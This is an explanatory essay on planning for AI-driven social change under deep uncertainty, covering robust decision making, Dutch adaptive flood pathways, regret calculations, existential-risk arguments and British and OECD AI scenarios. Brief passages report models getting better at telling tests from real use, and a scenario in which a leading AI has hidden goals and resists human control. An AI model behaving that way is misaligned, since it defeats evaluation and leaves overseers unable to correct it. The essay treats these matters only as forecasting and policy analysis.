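# Planning for large social change from AI when its form is uncertain

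## The planning problem and its terms

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to change society greatly, but they disagree about how much, how fast and in what form. Some expect jobs and institutions to change gradually over decades. Others expect a few years of upheaval, and some of them regard human extinction as a real possibility. Governments have to plan before this disagreement is settled, because a child who starts school in 2026 will look for work around 2040, unemployment and pension schemes take years to redesign, and laws and security arrangements adopted now will still be in force when the outcome becomes clear.

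*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the resulting bind an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report describes three plausible courses for AI progress up to 2030: it slows for lack of data or energy, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates sharply because AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

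As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. In September, OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey had given AI only a 30 percent chance of solving one by 2040. More than a billion people use AI. It has also caused alarm, and *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026) lists hacking by OpenAI's agents among the notable events of the months before October.

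### Deep uncertainty and ordinary risk

An insurer pricing a car policy does not know whether a particular driver will crash, but it can estimate the probability from records of thousands of similar drivers. Decision theorists have called this situation *risk* since the economist Frank Knight distinguished it from uncertainty in 1921. Parents who ask what their ten-year-old should study to earn a living in 2045 have no such records. They do not know which occupations will exist, and two well-informed advisers may disagree about how, if at all, schooling would lead to income in an economy full of capable machines. The parents face *deep uncertainty*, a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are.

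*Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, an introduction by the American research organisation RAND, adds disagreement about how to value the outcomes. This matters for AI because people who accept the same forecast can still want different policies. For example, a government official may give more weight to security, while an investor may care more about innovation.

Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that AI policy belongs in this category, at least for AI in public services. There is no agreed definition of AI, so officials cannot tell where the decision begins and ends. A system may act on a pattern that no one meant it to use. And the technology can change faster than the rules written for it. More information would reduce only some of this uncertainty. Nordström does not extend the claim to all technology. Engineers improved the combustion engine in steps that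 people could foresee, whereas the effects of the telephone and the internet came as a surprise. The argument concerned the narrow systems of 2021, and the general-purpose models that followed have many more uses to foresee.

If the uncertainty is of this kind, advice based on a single forecast may do harm. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that prediction-based advice can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when experts and officials are sure to be surprised. The alternative is to plan for many futures at once. The parents' problem can illustrate the terms used in this kind of planning.

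A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test a plan, not to predict. Suppose the parents consider one scenario in which bookkeeping still pays well in 2045 and another in which machines do nearly all of it. *Regret* is the gap between what a policy achieves in a given future and what the best available policy would have achieved there. Early specialisation in bookkeeping carries no regret if the trade survives and a great deal if it disappears. A broad education carries moderate regret either way, so it is a *robust policy*, one that does acceptably well across many possible futures, even if it is best in none. Teaching the child to read well is a *no-regret policy*, worth having in every future considered. The parents might also agree to think again if local firms stop hiring junior bookkeepers. That event would be a *trigger*, an observable event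 or measurement, named in advance, that prompts a planned response or a review. For governments, one trigger that Sarma and colleagues propose is AI systems becoming able to complete software projects of several weeks on their own.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

Forecasts about AI often conflict less than they seem to, because forecasters are dating different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three such events in a synthesis that language models drafted and the human authors checked. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people use that capability in ordinary products and workflows. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become large enough to measure. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology from invention into products, organisations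 and daily use. *Transformative AI* is AI whose effect on economy and society is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, so the term refers to the end of this process.

Computer scientists usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast transformation, so two forecasts that seem to conflict can both be right. A computer scientist may predict artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at human level or better, by 2030, and an economist may predict no major effect on employment until 2045.

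Forecasts depend heavily on which question is asked. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including economic deployment. They also list the 69-year gap among the survey's framing effects, so some of it may come from the wording rather than a considered view that uptake will be slow. Definitions don't explain all the disagreement, since people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timing and danger.

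The distinction helps planners decide what to watch. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software is dangerous from the day one attacker obtains it, even if hardly anyone else uses it, so security policy has to follow capability. Policy on employment and education can follow measured changes in the economy, which usually leave more time, though how much more is uncertain. Factories took decades to turn electrification into higher productivity, but software spreads faster than electrical wiring did, and a sufficiently capable AI system might help deploy itself. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which can make capability hard to establish.

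### Prevention, adaptation and resilience

A society can reduce the harm from AI through prevention or adaptation. *Prevention* here means influencing which AI systems developers build or who has access to them. It includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests, as well as *nonproliferation*, which means policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. *Adaptation* means changes in society that reduce the harm done by a given AI capability at a given level of use.

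In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish between prevention and adaptation. A developer who trains a model not to write fraudulent emails is practising prevention. A company that assumes criminals will have a model that writes them anyway, and so trains its staff and restricts access to sensitive files, is adapting. The paper compares this with climate policy, where cutting emissions tackles the cause and adaptation limits the damage from the warming that still occurs. It recommends both for AI, arguing that prevention gets harder as training costs fall and more actors can build a given system, and that it tends to block good uses along with bad ones. For example, a model that refuses a bioterrorist's question may also refuse a biologist who asks the same one.

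*Resilience* is the capacity to absorb shocks and keep essential functions working, even when nobody foresaw the shock. Adaptation usually responds to a harm that someone has identified. An unemployment insurance scheme that can handle a sudden surge of claims provides resilience whether the cause is AI, a pandemic or a banking crisis. Writers disagree about how the two terms relate. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to adapt, while Bengio and colleagues treat adaptation as one part of resilience, along with resisting, absorbing and recovering from a shock.

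The different terms reflect a substantive disagreement, because *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points to a tension between preserving an existing system and transforming it. For example, retraining clerks for other clerical jobs preserves the current labour market, but if clerical work as a whole is shrinking, retraining may only delay a larger change.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that managing AI risk over the long term requires incident response and resilience, particularly where prevention is difficult, but acknowledges that preparing for unknown incidents is hard. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete research on whether resilience measures work against AI-related harms, and many of their examples come from older fields such as disaster planning and public health.

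### Three ways to discount existential risk

*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity recovers. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. People who say policy should discount existential risk from AI may mean any of three things.

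Some think the probability of human extinction from AI is close to zero. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that view from LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term. Others disagree. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that the risk is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, has put it at 10 to 20 percent. A planner who sides with LeCun can leave extinction out of the plan and spend the money on other problems, of which there may be many. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI is already doing harm.

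A different objection, made by Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, is that nobody has a sound basis for any number. Insurers estimate risk from past cases, but no past case resembles human extinction through AI. Nor is there a theory of AI and the politics around it comparable to the physics that astronomers use to calculate the danger from asteroids. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, while the median superforecaster, a person with a strong record on other questions, put it at 0.38 percent. Track records cannot settle who is right, because by Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation it could take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify a forecaster who always rounds tiny probabilities up to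 1 percent.

The resulting plan is to choose measures that help even if the risk is negligible, and to reject burdensome restrictions on AI development that only a high estimate of the risk could justify. A reader commenting on the essay fairly objects that such great uncertainty also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that these restrictions would probably increase the risk. They leave their defense of that claim to a later essay.

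Still others accept that the risk may be substantial but give no special moral weight to the future generations who would never be born. This changes the plan less than one might expect. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10 percent for existential catastrophe from AI, 3 percent for existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17 percent. At a constant rate, that is roughly 1.85 percent per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, out of fewer than 9 billion. An individual's risk of dying in one in the next decade is then at least five-ninths of 1.85 percent, or about 1 percent.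 For an American, that is around ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that people would each pay $100,000, more than a year's output per person, to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. In most versions of Jones's model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no value. A planner who gives them no value therefore still funds prevention, and drops only projects that do little for people now alive, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

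The calculation starts from a probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can supply. Shulman and Thornley admit that the AI figures are the most speculative of the three, but argue that the estimates need not be accurate because it is often enough for the risk to exceed some low value. Much of the dispute is about whether the risk exceeds that value.

### The main positions

Planners in Lempert's tradition don't try to predict which future is likely and instead look for policies that would work in many. Those who regard AI as a normal technology expect it to change society gradually as it spreads, as electricity did, with people and institutions in control throughout. Other sceptics about catastrophe welcome fast change and see delay as the greater danger. Critics of AI hype think that companies exaggerate what their systems can do, and that talk of extinction distracts from harms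 already happening. By contrast, some people believe that an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research, may be only a few years off, in which case most of the preparation has to happen before its effects show up in economic statistics.

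## Planning for many futures instead of forecasting one

Lempert and like-minded analysts would use a good forecast where one exists, and would look for the single best policy where the risks are well understood. But they object that planners often delay decisions to wait for a forecast that nobody has good reason to trust.

In conventional analysis, the parties first agree on how likely each future is, and an analyst then works out which policy does best on average. With AI, the parties may never agree on those likelihoods. A government might defend better unemployment insurance with a forecast that AI will eliminate a fifth of office jobs by 2032. Opponents could then argue against the policy just by casting doubt on that figure, even though the insurance might be worth its cost if AI eliminated only a twentieth of those jobs. Forecasting can also draw attention to what is easiest to forecast,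 such as next year's benchmark scores, and away from harder questions, such as whether the courts could handle a large increase in AI-written lawsuits.

Planners can start with the policies on offer rather than a forecast, ask under what conditions each policy would fail, and then ask how much to worry about those conditions. People who disagree about the future may still agree on a decision. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion and someone who expects fifty years of slow diffusion could both want hospitals to be able to run for a week without their computers, the first because they fear rogue AI and the second because they fear ordinary criminals. Lempert thinks this approach can fix the breakdown in communication between experts, officials and the public.

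### Robust decision making

The approach began with a dispute at RAND in the 1980s over computer simulations of war. When a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged the modellers to predict the outcome before the fighting began. The modellers declined, saying their simulations provided insight, not predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use that insight was. One answer is that a model too crude to predict a battle may still show which mix of forces would cope with the widest range of attacks.

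RAND describes *robust decision making* as a framework for identifying strategies that may be robust, the weaknesses of each and the trade-offs among them. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) explain the method using an early example, a study of climate policy by David Robalino and Robert Lempert.

The parties begin by framing the decision: they list their goals, the policies open to them, the uncertainties they cannot control and how each policy leads to results. Robalino and Lempert, for example, wanted to know whether governments should subsidise low-carbon technology as well as tax carbon, so they compared a tax, a subsidy, both and neither. To link these policies to results, they built a simulation in which many producers choose between energy technologies and learn from one another's experience.

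The analysts then run every policy through many futures. Robalino and Lempert's simulation had thirty uncertain inputs, such as how quickly clean technology becomes cheaper and how much damage warming does. They used 1,611 combinations of values for these inputs and treated each combination as one future. All of the futures reproduced the historical record from 1950 to 2000, so a forecaster could have cited that fit to defend any one of them. Yet their projections of emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

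Next, the analysts look for what a policy's failures have in common. In the climate study, the tax alone did slightly better than the combination in futures where clean technology spread easily and warming did little damage, but much worse in the others. The subsidy alone and inaction consistently did worse than both.

The parties can now revise the policies to deal with the failures, often by building in a response to new information. Robalino and Lempert's simulation included such responses from the start. The tax returned to its initial level if the economy fell into recession, and the subsidy ended once the technology had either reached a set market share or clearly failed to.

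The next step is to test the conclusion again by searching for futures that would overturn it. Robalino and Lempert had a program search for such futures among the inputs they had not yet explored. It ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. However, every future it could examine came from the same simulation, so it could not have exposed a mistake in the simulation's design.

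A labour ministry could test a plan for AI in the same way. Suppose it intends to retrain clerks whose jobs disappear. It might find that retraining works whether automation is fast or slow, but fails when automation reaches several clerical occupations within the same two years, because the retrained clerks then compete for the same few vacancies. The ministry would learn that its plan depends on this not happening, without having to estimate how likely it is. It could then add temporary wage insurance and run the test again.

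### Adaptive pathways in Dutch flood planning

Some policies are robust because officials can change them as they learn more. *Adaptive pathways* are plans with a sequence of options and triggers for switching from one to the next. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues set out a version of this approach in 2013, using the Rhine delta as their case. The Dutch government plans its flood defences this way.

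When the Dutch national weather institute published new climate scenarios in 2006, officials had to update the strategic plans based on the old ones. This gave planners a practical reason to want a method that depends less on any one set of scenarios. Pathway planners ask how far the sea can rise before a particular barrier no longer gives the required protection, instead of how far it will rise by 2100. The barrier's *tipping point* is the sea level at which its protection falls short. New scenarios may change the date at which the sea is expected to reach that level, but not the level itself.

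The trigger has to come before the tipping point, because a replacement takes time to build. Suppose a barrier fails once the sea has risen by 100 centimetres, and a new one takes 25 years to build. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, construction must begin at 75 centimetres. At 2 centimetres a year, it must begin at 50. Planners therefore have to watch the speed of the change as well as its size.

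In 2014 the Delta Programme, which coordinates Dutch policy on flood safety and fresh water, submitted 14 pathways to parliament. Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues (2017), some of whom worked on the programme, describe them in *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management*. The plans run to 2100, with €17 billion allocated for the period to 2028. The map for the Rotterdam area includes work to start at once, long-term options such as changing how the Rhine's water divides among its branches, and steps that keep those options open, such as reserving land to widen rivers. Nobody can build on the reserved land in the meantime, and politicians have to resist pressure to release it.

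According to the Delta Programme's *Adaptive delta management*, experts from six national institutes track eight indicators and report every year, and officials review the whole strategy every six years. A trigger can lead to research instead of immediate construction. For example, when the experts reported that sea-level rise might be accelerating, the minister responded in 2019 with a research programme lasting several years.

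The Maeslantkering, a storm surge barrier near Rotterdam, shows how one choice limits the next. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often. Officials could let the water get higher before closing it, but they would then have to strengthen dikes, keep land free for that work and build higher on the land outside the dikes (Deltaprogramma, the programme's Dutch-language outline for 2026). The country's storm surge barriers will in any case reach the end of their working lives in the second half of the century (Deltaprogramma, 2026). The delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, wants preparations to replace the Maeslantkering to start now (DutchNews, *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns*, 2026).

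That advice came from the second six-yearly review, which concluded in September 2026 that continuing on the present course was not an option. The reviewers sorted existing choices into those that will last, those that need adjusting and those for which the country should prepare alternatives, as the water board HHNK describes in *Delta Program Review Highlights the Need for Additional Measures and Decisions*. Verdaas called for spending on water to rise from about 1 percent of GDP to at least 2 percent, and warned that even this would not prevent all the damage. The reviewers called for a new course before the old one had failed, as an adaptive plan requires, but the government still has to find the money.

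It is harder to establish whether pathways lead to better decisions. In a 2013 survey of people attending the programme's congress, 72 percent of respondents agreed that the programme successfully connected short-term decisions with long-term goals, but only 47 percent rated its use of pathways positively. These are the opinions of people close to the programme, and nobody can yet compare the defences of 2080 with those a conventional plan would have produced.

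Bloemen and colleagues also report limits that matter for AI. The approach works best when a gradual trend, such as sea-level rise, drives the decision. Peak river flows vary so much that, even if the climate changes rapidly, engineers may need 30 to 40 years of measurements to distinguish the change from ordinary variation. Planners of the freshwater supply had to pause their work on tipping points because the policy goals were too vague to show when a measure would have failed.

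Some measures need no trigger. Dutch engineers protect the coast by adding sand every year, and they can add more or less as the sea rises. Similarly, if an unemployment scheme pays out automatically as claims rise, no official has to decide that the disruption has begun. But a sudden disruption from AI might arrive before any indicator changes. A pathway that begins with waiting would then be of little use, so planners have to decide how much protection to build in advance.

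### A worked example

An invented example shows how planners might make that choice and why the answer depends on the rule they use. A society can wait, build shock absorbers early (such as stronger unemployment insurance and backup systems for hospitals) or restrict AI heavily. AI may then change society slowly, steadily or through sudden disruption. The table gives the payoff of each policy in each future on an arbitrary scale, with the regret in brackets.

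| Policy | Slow | Steady | Sudden | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 (0) | 4 (5) | −20 (20) | −20 | 20 |
| Build shock absorbers early | 8 (2) | 9 (0) | −4 (4) | −4 | 4 |
| Restrict AI heavily | 5 (5) | 6 (3) | 0 (0) | 0 | 5 |

An option's regret in each future is the best payoff in that column minus the option's own payoff. In the slow future the best payoff is 10, from waiting, so shock absorbers have a regret of 10 − 8 = 2 and restriction has a regret of 10 − 5 = 5. The best payoff is 9 in the steady future and 0 in the sudden one, so waiting has a regret of 0 − (−20) = 20 if disruption is sudden.

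Under the *maximin* rule, a planner chooses the option with the best worst case. This is restriction, whose worst payoff is 0, compared with −4 for shock absorbers and −20 for waiting. Under *minimax regret*, the planner chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret. This is shock absorbers, with a maximum regret of 4, compared with 5 for restriction and 20 for waiting.

Neither rule uses probabilities. A forecaster would instead calculate *expected utility*, the average payoff weighted by how likely each future is. If the forecaster gives the slow, steady and sudden futures probabilities of 85, 10 and 5 percent, the results are:

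- Wait: 0.85 × 10 + 0.10 × 4 + 0.05 × (−20) = 7.9
- Build shock absorbers early: 0.85 × 8 + 0.10 × 9 + 0.05 × (−4) = 7.5
- Restrict AI heavily: 0.85 × 5 + 0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × 0 = 4.85

The forecaster chooses to wait, but by a thin margin. If the forecaster raises the probability of sudden disruption from 5 to 8 percent and lowers that of slow change to 82 percent, waiting scores 7.0 and shock absorbers score 7.14. The decision depends on the difference between 5 and 8 percent, a distinction few people could defend for an event of this kind.

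The planner can also calculate how likely sudden disruption must be to change which option is best. Suppose only the slow and sudden futures are possible, and sudden disruption has probability *p*. The expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, for waiting and 8(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 8 − 12*p*, for shock absorbers. Waiting is better when 10 − 30*p* is greater than 8 − 12*p*, which means *p* is less than 1 in 9, or about 11 percent. Restriction, with an expected payoff of 5 − 5*p*, is better than shock absorbers only when *p* is above 3 in 7, or about 43 percent.

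If a policy is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 11 percent, people who put the risk at 15 percent and at 40 percent can both support it. Someone who puts it at 2 percent will still disagree with them, but only about whether the risk is above 11 percent.

### Objections to the method

The results depend heavily on the payoffs in the table, which somebody has to choose. If the payoff for waiting under sudden disruption is −10 instead of −20, waiting stops being the better choice when the probability of disruption reaches 1 in 4, rather than 1 in 9. The list of futures matters just as much. A critic of restriction might add one in which a rival country takes a commanding lead in AI, with payoffs of 6 for waiting, 5 for shock absorbers and −15 for restriction. Maximin then favours shock absorbers. An analyst who leaves a future out in effect gives it a probability of zero without having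 to defend that number.

Practitioners of robust decision making partly address this by building their list of futures with people who disagree, including the future each group fears or expects, and searching for cases that would overturn the conclusion. They can also repeat the test with different measures of value, since readers can't see from a single scale how someone weighed lost wages against lost lives. These methods don't help with a future nobody has imagined, and Mogensen and Thorstad accept that some of this ignorance will always remain.

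Ignoring probabilities can also waste information. Suppose good evidence showed that the chance of sudden disruption was one in a million. Maximin would still favour restriction, which gives up 5 points in the slow future to guard against that disruption, and minimax regret would still favour shock absorbers, which give up 2.

Expected-utility theorists conclude that a rough probability is better than none. The philosopher John Broome, writing about climate change, concedes that the evidence does not fix all the probabilities, but advises policymakers to make their best guess: "Stick with expected value theory, since it is very well founded". The theory rests on mathematical results, the best known by the statistician Leonard Savage, showing that people whose choices satisfy certain consistency conditions choose as if they had assigned a probability to each future and maximised expected utility.

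Minimax regret violates one such condition. Suppose a total ban on AI is added to the example, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 2. The best payoff under sudden disruption is now 2, so the largest regret rises to 6 for shock absorbers but stays at 5 for restriction, and the rule now selects restriction. Adding the ban changes the decision even though nobody using the rule would choose the ban itself, which has a regret of 10 in the slow future.

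Lempert and colleagues can accept much of this, because robust decision making does not require ignoring probabilities. Robalino and Lempert, for example, mapped which climate policy was better for each combination of the probability that warming would do great damage and the probability that markets would be slow to adopt new technology. Their map had the same purpose as the figure of 1 in 9. If every credible estimate falls on the same side of the line where the better policy changes, the forecaster and the robust planner will make the same choice. They choose differently when credible estimates fall on both sides, as may well happen with AI.

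### The reply from robust satisficing

For such cases, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, propose a different standard called *robust satisficing*. Decision-makers first decide what outcome would be good enough, and choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. Mogensen and Thorstad examine a version in which the circumstances are different probability estimates, all compatible with the evidence.

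In the example with two futures, suppose experts' estimates of the probability of sudden disruption range from 1 to 30 percent, and the society will accept any expected payoff of at least 4. Building shock absorbers is the robust choice because it meets this standard as long as the probability is no more than 1 in 3, which covers every expert's estimate. Waiting and restriction both fall short once the probability passes 1 in 5, so they fail on the highest estimate.

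This rule is attractive because it does not base the whole decision on one estimate. A policy that is optimal under Broome's best guess may be disastrous under another estimate that the evidence does not rule out. Maximin errs in the other direction because it judges policies only by the most pessimistic view, however many moderate views there are.

A serious objection comes from Savage's work. To say that a policy is acceptable on *more* estimates than its rival, the planner has to measure how many, and the obvious way is to give every estimate between 1 and 30 percent equal weight. That looks like a probability distribution over probabilities, and it averages to a single figure of 15.5 percent. The planner had refused to name a probability but now has one, and could have maximised expected utility from the start.

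Mogensen and Thorstad reply that a probability distribution covers possibilities of which exactly one is true. If the evidence supports only a range of estimates, then no estimate within it is the true one, and weights spread across the range are not probabilities. They acknowledge weaknesses in this reply. Analysts of deep uncertainty often write as if a correct probability existed but was unknown. The reply also fails when planners count futures instead of estimates, because exactly one of those futures will happen. In the AI example, the society can avoid the problem because shock absorbers are acceptable on every estimate, so the planner does not need to count estimates. The problem returns whenever each of two policies is acceptable on some estimates where the other is not.

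Mogensen and Thorstad use an analogy to elections to explain why a planner should settle for a "good enough" policy instead of choosing the one that comes out best on the most estimates. Each estimate is a voter. Suppose 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon tax and subsidy, and 40 percent prefer the tax alone. If each voter names one favourite, the mix wins. If the ballot offers two versions of the mix, its supporters may split evenly between them, and the tax wins with 40 percent. Under *approval voting*, voters endorse every option they find acceptable, so most supporters of one mix would endorse the other as well. Officials can always divide a policy proposal into several variants, and the number of variants should not determine the choice.

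The argument works only if "acceptable" means reaching a fixed level. Lempert and colleagues usually define it as small regret, but a policy's regret depends on which other policies are available, as the total ban showed. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed threshold, especially for catastrophic risk. If every available policy ended in human extinction, each would have zero regret, even though none would be acceptable.

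The dispute over robust decision making is not settled. Approval voting may be better than counting favourites, but other voting methods may be better still, and some of them need no threshold. BSPS's *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses flood walls as an example to discuss whether robust decision making is a standard for what makes a decision right or a practical technique. If it is a technique, its users should be able to show that it gets results. They can't do so yet, because the results of long-term policies take decades to appear and existing studies mostly examine how people use and perceive the tools.

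Planners must also justify their choice of threshold. In the AI example, all three policies would meet a threshold of 0, so it would not help planners choose between them. A threshold of 9 would favour waiting, the only policy that reaches it on any estimate. Robust satisficing lets planners avoid estimating exactly how likely disruption is, but they must say how bad an outcome society should be prepared to accept. Elected politicians may be better able to judge that than to forecast AI, though they will not necessarily agree.

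## How governments build and use AI scenarios

To test a policy against many futures, a government needs a set of scenarios. In Britain, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science), headed by the government's chief scientific adviser, has produced two sets of AI scenarios for 2030. It developed the first in 2023 and published the second in June 2026.

### The British scenarios

For GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), officials consulted more than 70 experts and sorted 27 open questions into five broad uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. They described two extreme but plausible outcomes for each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. They then checked every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that were inconsistent, which left 13. The experts voted on these,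 and the officials chose five that seemed varied and interesting enough.

GO-Science prepared the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, and acknowledged that it might have missed some evidence. It still identified three "low regret" aims that looked worthwhile across the scenarios: reducing bias in AI models, teaching people to use AI safely, and cooperating more closely with other countries.

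For GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), officials rewrote the evidence and the stories but kept most of the structure. They made job losses a separate uncertainty from adoption, since a society can use AI widely without replacing many workers. This brought the number of uncertainties to six, each scored from 1 to 5. The scale covers only what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than in 2026.

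| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough judgements. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, for example, while the main text gives it a 3.

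In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 for lack of computing power, good data and better designs. AI writes nearly all code, but legal worries, unreliability and public opposition discourage organisations from giving it much freedom. Mainly junior staff lose their jobs, and the economy gains little. In Open Frontier, AI is equally capable but the market is more competitive. Models that anyone can download are almost as good as the best proprietary ones, so both businesses and criminals can adapt them cheaply. Attackers generally outpace defenders, and operators occasionally lose control of their systems.

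In the next two scenarios, AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks. Under Augmented Growth, employers keep people in charge of most work, many new jobs appear, and unemployment stays stable while the economy booms. Earlier accidents have pushed developers and governments to make AI safer. Under Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market and most British firms automate whatever they can. Only half of the workers they replace find new jobs. Unemployment reaches recession levels, and the fall in consumer spending cancels out almost all the growth AI would have brought.

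Both scenarios have the same capability score, so a finance ministry that tracked only what AI can do could not tell which one the country was heading for. It would also need to track whether firms were using AI to produce more or to employ fewer people.

Take-Off describes an intelligence explosion in which AI takes over AI research. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task. The United States and China are in an arms race, so people dismiss safety warnings and let the leading system run critical services. That system has acquired hidden goals in training and resists human control. The economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom, even though unemployment is above recession levels.

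In all five scenarios, AI improves and its use spreads, though obstacles hold some organisations back. Routine office work also changes in all of them, even where few people lose their jobs, and rivalry between states continues. GO-Science concludes that AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm if governments do not intervene, and that significant harm does not require dramatic gains in capability. It also expects a few large companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI, although in one scenario, Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at the top.

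GO-Science does not assign likelihoods to its scenarios. It treats the future of AI as deeply uncertain, in a way that more data or calculation cannot resolve, and it expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios. If so, the probability of any one complete scenario would mean little. But a department that can fund only one programme still has to decide how much weight to give Take-Off relative to Slow Burn, and the scenarios do not help with that decision.

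The scenarios also assume no policy response from the UK government, so that officials can use them to test policies. If Transformation Economy already included a large retraining scheme, for example, officials could not use it to find out what such a scheme would add. In the 2023 set, GO-Science called it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030.

GO-Science suggests that officials test policies against each scenario, and that they also choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. They can also introduce a shock, such as the unexpected failure of safety checks, and see whether their plans would still work.

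### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a narrower exercise in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty et al., 2026) covers what AI will be able to do and largely leaves out its effects on society. It is based on a review of research, interviews with experts and projections of existing trends.

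One of those trends is the length of the tasks AI can complete. Researchers measure it by how long a human expert would need for a task that the AI completes in half of its attempts. The table shows what each trajectory assumes about this measure, and the result for software engineering.

| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
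| Progress stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30 percent longer | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles at the current rate | 24 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10 percent faster | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

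Hobbs and colleagues assigned no probabilities to the four scenarios and concluded that the evidence could not rule out any of them. By 2030, AI might be barely more advanced than it was in 2025, or it might broadly surpass human abilities. The experts they consulted expected progress to slow or continue, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

The pace of AI progress depends heavily on whether the methods behind recent gains keep working. Developers have improved AI reasoning by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. If those gains do not carry over to other kinds of work, progress may slow. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and developers can probably keep enlarging their training runs until about 2030.

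Abilities may also improve unevenly. In a variation Hobbs and colleagues call "Forgetful AI", systems can carry out long tasks but cannot retain what they learn on the job. An employer might then automate individual projects but still need people who know the organisation.

### Planning by capability

An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the pandemic that came was COVID-19, which people could spread without symptoms. British preparations had not anticipated this, and *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that this oversight made the response ineffective. Officials had rightly expected a pandemic but had prepared for only one kind. A plan to isolate people who look ill works badly if many carriers feel well, whereas the ability to test large numbers of people quickly would help against either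 virus.

Mengesha and colleagues think governments are making a mistake with AI when they rank threats by likelihood and prepare for the most likely ones. The UK's national security risk assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any that officials expect less than once in 100,000 years. A new kind of AI crisis could easily fall outside those limits.

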